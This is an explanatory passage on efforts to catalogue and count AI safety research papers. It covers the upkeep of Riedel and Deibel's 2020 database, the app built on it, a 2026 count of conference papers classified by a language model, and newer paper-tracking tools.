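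It is still unclear why meta safety did not fall, since outdated lists should miss governance papers as well as technical ones. Kirchner and colleagues did not check whether the missed papers were mostly technical, and they did not count the safety organizations separately.

Missing papers probably account for much of the fall from 73 to 50, since the count was made before 2020 ended and a successor to the database also missed papers. To find out how much, someone would have to search again for 2019 and 2020 papers from the same 17 organizations, using the same criteria, and see whether the 2020 technical count rises most. They would also have to date every paper by its first appearance, because the original rule would now place some 2020 preprints in 2021 or later.

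## Whether the database was maintained, and what replaced it

Riedel and Deibel expected to look for the missing 2020 papers themselves. They called the December 2020 release an initial version and predicted that coverage of every year would improve. In the comments under their post, Riedel mentioned a review in 2021 and a "next version".

Riedel and Deibel hoped to add finer categories, such as governance, transparency and philosophy, if enough people were interested. They also wanted to cover more work from outside the safety organizations and from before 2016, and to add commentary on individual papers. They considered covering blog posts thoroughly in 2021, but first they needed a way to filter them. Google Scholar doesn't collect citations to forum posts, so they would have had to find the notable ones by upvotes or number of comments.

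Riedel and Deibel also suggested that a graduate student in AI safety could maintain and expand the database for a year as a side project, and Riedel encouraged Steinhardt to nudge his own students to do this. Riedel and Deibel asked readers to report even small benefits from the database, such as a donation decision it had informed, to help them decide whether to put in more effort. No comment under the post mentions such a decision, although donors may have written to them privately.

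### Updates since 2020

The known changes to the database are small. Riedel added the papers by Hendrycks, Wong and Cohen on the day of release, and he and Deibel added the license in May 2021. No later version has turned up. Their Alignment Forum post still presented the first version in February 2026, as did the EA Forum copy in August 2026. By May 2024 a reader of the LessWrong post had asked whether there was any hope of an update, and no reply appears there. Riedel and Deibel may have changed the Zotero library without announcing it, since they offered to send a current copy to anyone who wrote to them.

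Alex and colleagues used the 2020 records for the RAFT benchmark, and Kirchner and colleagues used them as the starting point for their 2022 collection.

### The AI Safety Papers app

The most visible addition was a website, AI Safety Papers. Ozzie Gooen of the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute, a group that works on forecasting and evaluation for altruistic purposes, built it in a few weeks and announced it on August 21, 2021. Gooen thought spreadsheets and Zotero files were fine for analysis but hard to browse casually.

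The site worked somewhat like Google Scholar restricted to AI safety. Visitors could search the records, follow tags or open the whole collection as a table. Many papers came with a summary from the Alignment Newsletter, which supplied some of the commentary that Riedel and Deibel had hoped to add. Gooen would search for a researcher or institution and read the summaries to get a sense of how promising they seemed. Donors need to make similar judgments, and this method relies on descriptions of the work instead of citation counts.

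One researcher, describing a first visit, said the site opened on an empty space with no hint of what to look for, and that the full table held too much to navigate. Searching for their own surname worked immediately, but they couldn't find a list of all the tags, found little of interest on a current research topic, and had to try two spellings to find OpenAI's work. OpenAI's blog post "AI and Compute" was missing because Riedel and Deibel had collected blog posts haphazardly, which a better search page would not have fixed. Another reader wanted a starting page for newcomers. Gooen agreed with much of the criticism and replied that he had made the site quickly for a small audience.

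In the announcement, Gooen wrote that Riedel and Deibel would probably update the database every several months, depending on interest, and that he would try to update the site to match. The newest data were already eight months old. In the comments, he said he expected to be busy with other projects and invited anyone to take over the site or make a better one. A reader later asked for papers from the previous couple of years and offered to help find them, but no reply appears in the comments.

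### Why upkeep took so much work

The slow parts of the work, corresponding with authors and classifying papers, must be repeated for every annual update. An update for 2021 would have meant writing to all 17 organizations again and judging every new candidate paper. The compilers would also have had to redate any preprints that journals had since published, and collect new citation counts without exceeding Google Scholar's limits.

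Riedel and Deibel needed experts to judge the difficult papers, but experts had other work to do. One full-time safety researcher, who kept a database of paper summaries, agreed that an open and exhaustive database would be valuable but thought full-time researchers would do more good by doing research than by summarizing everything. A graduate student who wanted to learn the field would be a sensible choice for the job, if one could be found.

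Regular scheduled reviews can at least keep a resource from going out of date unnoticed. In *Bryce Robertson's Quick takes*, Robertson describes such a schedule for AISafety.com, a website that lists resources for people in the field. Its maintainers had mostly updated it when they heard of changes. They continued to do this, but added scheduled reviews of the entire database behind each resource.

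### Counting conference papers with a language model

*How much of ML research is about AI safety?* (2026) used a language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, to classify all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, three of the main machine learning conferences. The model used each paper's title and abstract to assign it to one of four classes: AI safety; truthfulness, reliability and explainability; ethics and fairness; or general capabilities. It classed 2,328 papers, or 4.2%, as AI safety.

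| Year | Share on safety | Papers on safety | All accepted papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.3% | 9 | 2,701 |
| 2020 | 0.7% | 26 | 3,669 |
| 2021 | 0.7% | 31 | 4,674 |
| 2022 | 1.0% | 48 | 4,998 |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 101 | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 370 | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 744 | 12,249 |
| 2026, without NeurIPS | 8.3% | 999 | 11,979 |

The share rose about 25-fold from 2019, but the 2019 figure is based on only nine papers. Measured from 2020, the share still rose about twelvefold.

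The team does not report comparing the model's labels with human labels. Even if all nine papers in the 2019 figure were mistakes, the model wrongly accepted only about one paper in 300 that year. At that rate, it would have wrongly accepted fewer than 200 papers over the whole period. The rate could be higher in recent years, when more papers on other topics use safety terms.

Riedel and Deibel started from 17 organizations and covered everyone else poorly. The 2026 team took every accepted conference paper, whoever wrote it, but left out preprints, workshop papers, reports, blog posts and rejected submissions, which together make up much of the field. For 2019, the conference count has 9 safety papers, while the 2020 database has 92 technical papers in traditional formats. Only 34 of the 2,328 papers in the conference count concern policy, governance, strategy or forecasting.

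The two projects also define safety research differently. Riedel and Deibel considered whether a paper's authors would have written it if nobody worried about TAI. The model classified papers only by topic, so its 17 safety subfields include adversarial robustness, the subject of much of Riedel's argument with Steinhardt. That subfield has 298 papers and was the largest from 2020 to 2022. Interpretability overtook it in 2023 and now has 657 papers. Riedel and Deibel's test would probably have excluded many of the robustness papers.

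The model also scored each safety paper on a seven-point rubric for how centrally it addressed safety. The team also wanted to score relevance to existential risk, but found that language models judged this poorly and that people sometimes disagreed. Riedel and Deibel had faced a similar problem when judging a paper's motivation.

The 2026 count is much easier to check and repeat than the 2020 one, for which Riedel and Deibel published a tag for each paper but no reasons. The 2026 team published its prompts, its code and the model's reasoning for each safety paper, so a critic can see why the model accepted a paper and rerun the count under another rule.

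### Who gets credit for a paper

In a separate step, the team searched the full text of the safety papers for names from a list of safety organizations, training programs and funders. A language model then classified each mention as an affiliation, an acknowledgment or only a passing reference, and chose the organization that presumably led the work.

The ranking depends on which papers count for an organization. By papers led, the top three are MATS (48), a program that pairs new safety researchers with mentors; Mila (46), an AI institute in Montreal; and Google DeepMind (42). If every paper with at least one affiliated researcher counts, Google DeepMind has 107, OpenAI 74 and Anthropic 51. So Google DeepMind's researchers contributed to 65 safety papers that are counted as led by others.

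The rule for choosing the lead partly explains the order. A company counts as the lead only if its authors lead the paper, whereas a fellowship program can get the credit if the acknowledgments mention it. The team also credited noncommercial institutions more generously, and says Mila therefore got credit for some papers its members had only coauthored or mentored.

Both rankings credit papers differently from Riedel and Deibel, who split each paper equally among organizations. Suppose a MATS fellow leads a paper and lists the program as an affiliation, and one coauthor works at Google DeepMind. If both organizations were on the 2020 list, each would get half a paper. In the 2026 ranking by leadership, MATS gets the whole paper and Google DeepMind gets nothing. In the ranking that counts any affiliation, each gets a whole paper. Counting leadership suits a donor who wants to know which groups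 start projects, but it leaves out mentoring and other help, which may be a large laboratory's main contribution.

*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* instead measures the share of each company's research that concerns safety, which a company can't raise simply by publishing more of everything. Its author warns that the measurement is accurate but that its connection to what they really want to know is doubtful.

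A more basic problem for a database like Riedel and Deibel's is that the organizations' share of the field is falling. In 2019, 5 of the 9 safety papers had a link to a tracked organization or funder. In 2026, 150 of the 954 papers whose full text the team could retrieve had one, or about 16%. The team calls the decline slight, but it seems larger than that. Nine papers are too few for a reliable starting point, but the totals for all years imply that the share was about a third from 2019 to 2025, twice the 2026 figure. The team estimates that it missed about 10% of affiliations, far too few to explain the difference.

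The organizations are publishing more each year, but researchers outside them account for most of the growth. A database like the 2020 one would now leave out at least five of every six safety papers at these conferences, and its compilers would not find the missing papers by emailing the organizations. Many of these papers might fail the test of motivation, but the compilers would have to find and read them to know.

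The list of organizations would also need updating. Of the five organizations that lead the two rankings, only DeepMind and OpenAI were among the original 17, and Anthropic was not founded until 2021. The 2020 list also omits Open Philanthropy, the largest philanthropic funder in the conference count, which researchers acknowledged in 120 papers. They acknowledged the next two, the Long-Term Future Fund and the Future of Life Institute, in 10 and 8 papers.

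### Current tools for finding papers

Other projects have taken over the bibliographic half of Riedel and Deibel's work. *The Guardrail*, online by early February 2026, checks arXiv daily for new papers. It uses Gemini 3 Flash, a Google language model, to select those relevant to AI safety, file each under one of 10 areas and 52 narrower tags, and summarize its abstract in a sentence or two. When the site was announced, it also covered NeurIPS and ICLR papers, but only from 2025. It is useful for following new research but omits blog posts and reports that never reach arXiv. It also publishes a weekly list of ten papers ranked by significance and novelty, which requires the kind of judgment that Riedel and Deibel refused to make.

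*I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* (Corm, 2026) describes a different database, which covers older work. Corm built it while learning the field from scratch after a career in quantitative trading, to find datasets and techniques for new projects. Claude, Anthropic's language model, first gathered about 350 safety papers from its own searches and existing lists. Corm then collected about 8,000 papers that cited at least three of them, and had Claude read the roughly 3,000 that it was confident were about safety. The database held close to 4,000 papers when Corm announced it.

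Claude did the reading for Corm, which made it practical to run the kind of citation search that Riedel and Deibel had abandoned as too slow. The search still favors work connected to the first 350 papers and can easily miss a new line of research whose authors cite few of them. Corm suspects that the database is especially incomplete for 2020 and 2021.

Blog posts and papers that are not on arXiv are also underrepresented. A reader of Corm's post pointed out that the database had nothing from Distill, an online journal known for its interpretability research, and Corm found that it also lacked two papers from Transformer Circuits, another interpretability site. Claude also scored papers for novelty and applicability, but Corm advises against relying much on those scores.

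Academic researchers have built collections to answer their own research questions. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, analyzed 3,550 papers to study the tensions between AI safety and AI ethics. The conference team classified ethics and fairness separately from safety, so the two totals do not cover the same field.

Corm later began adding forum and blog posts, starting from the code for an older collection, the Alignment Research Dataset. The public copy of that dataset was out of date. Its maintainer was busy with other projects and told Corm, "I'm the main bottleneck".
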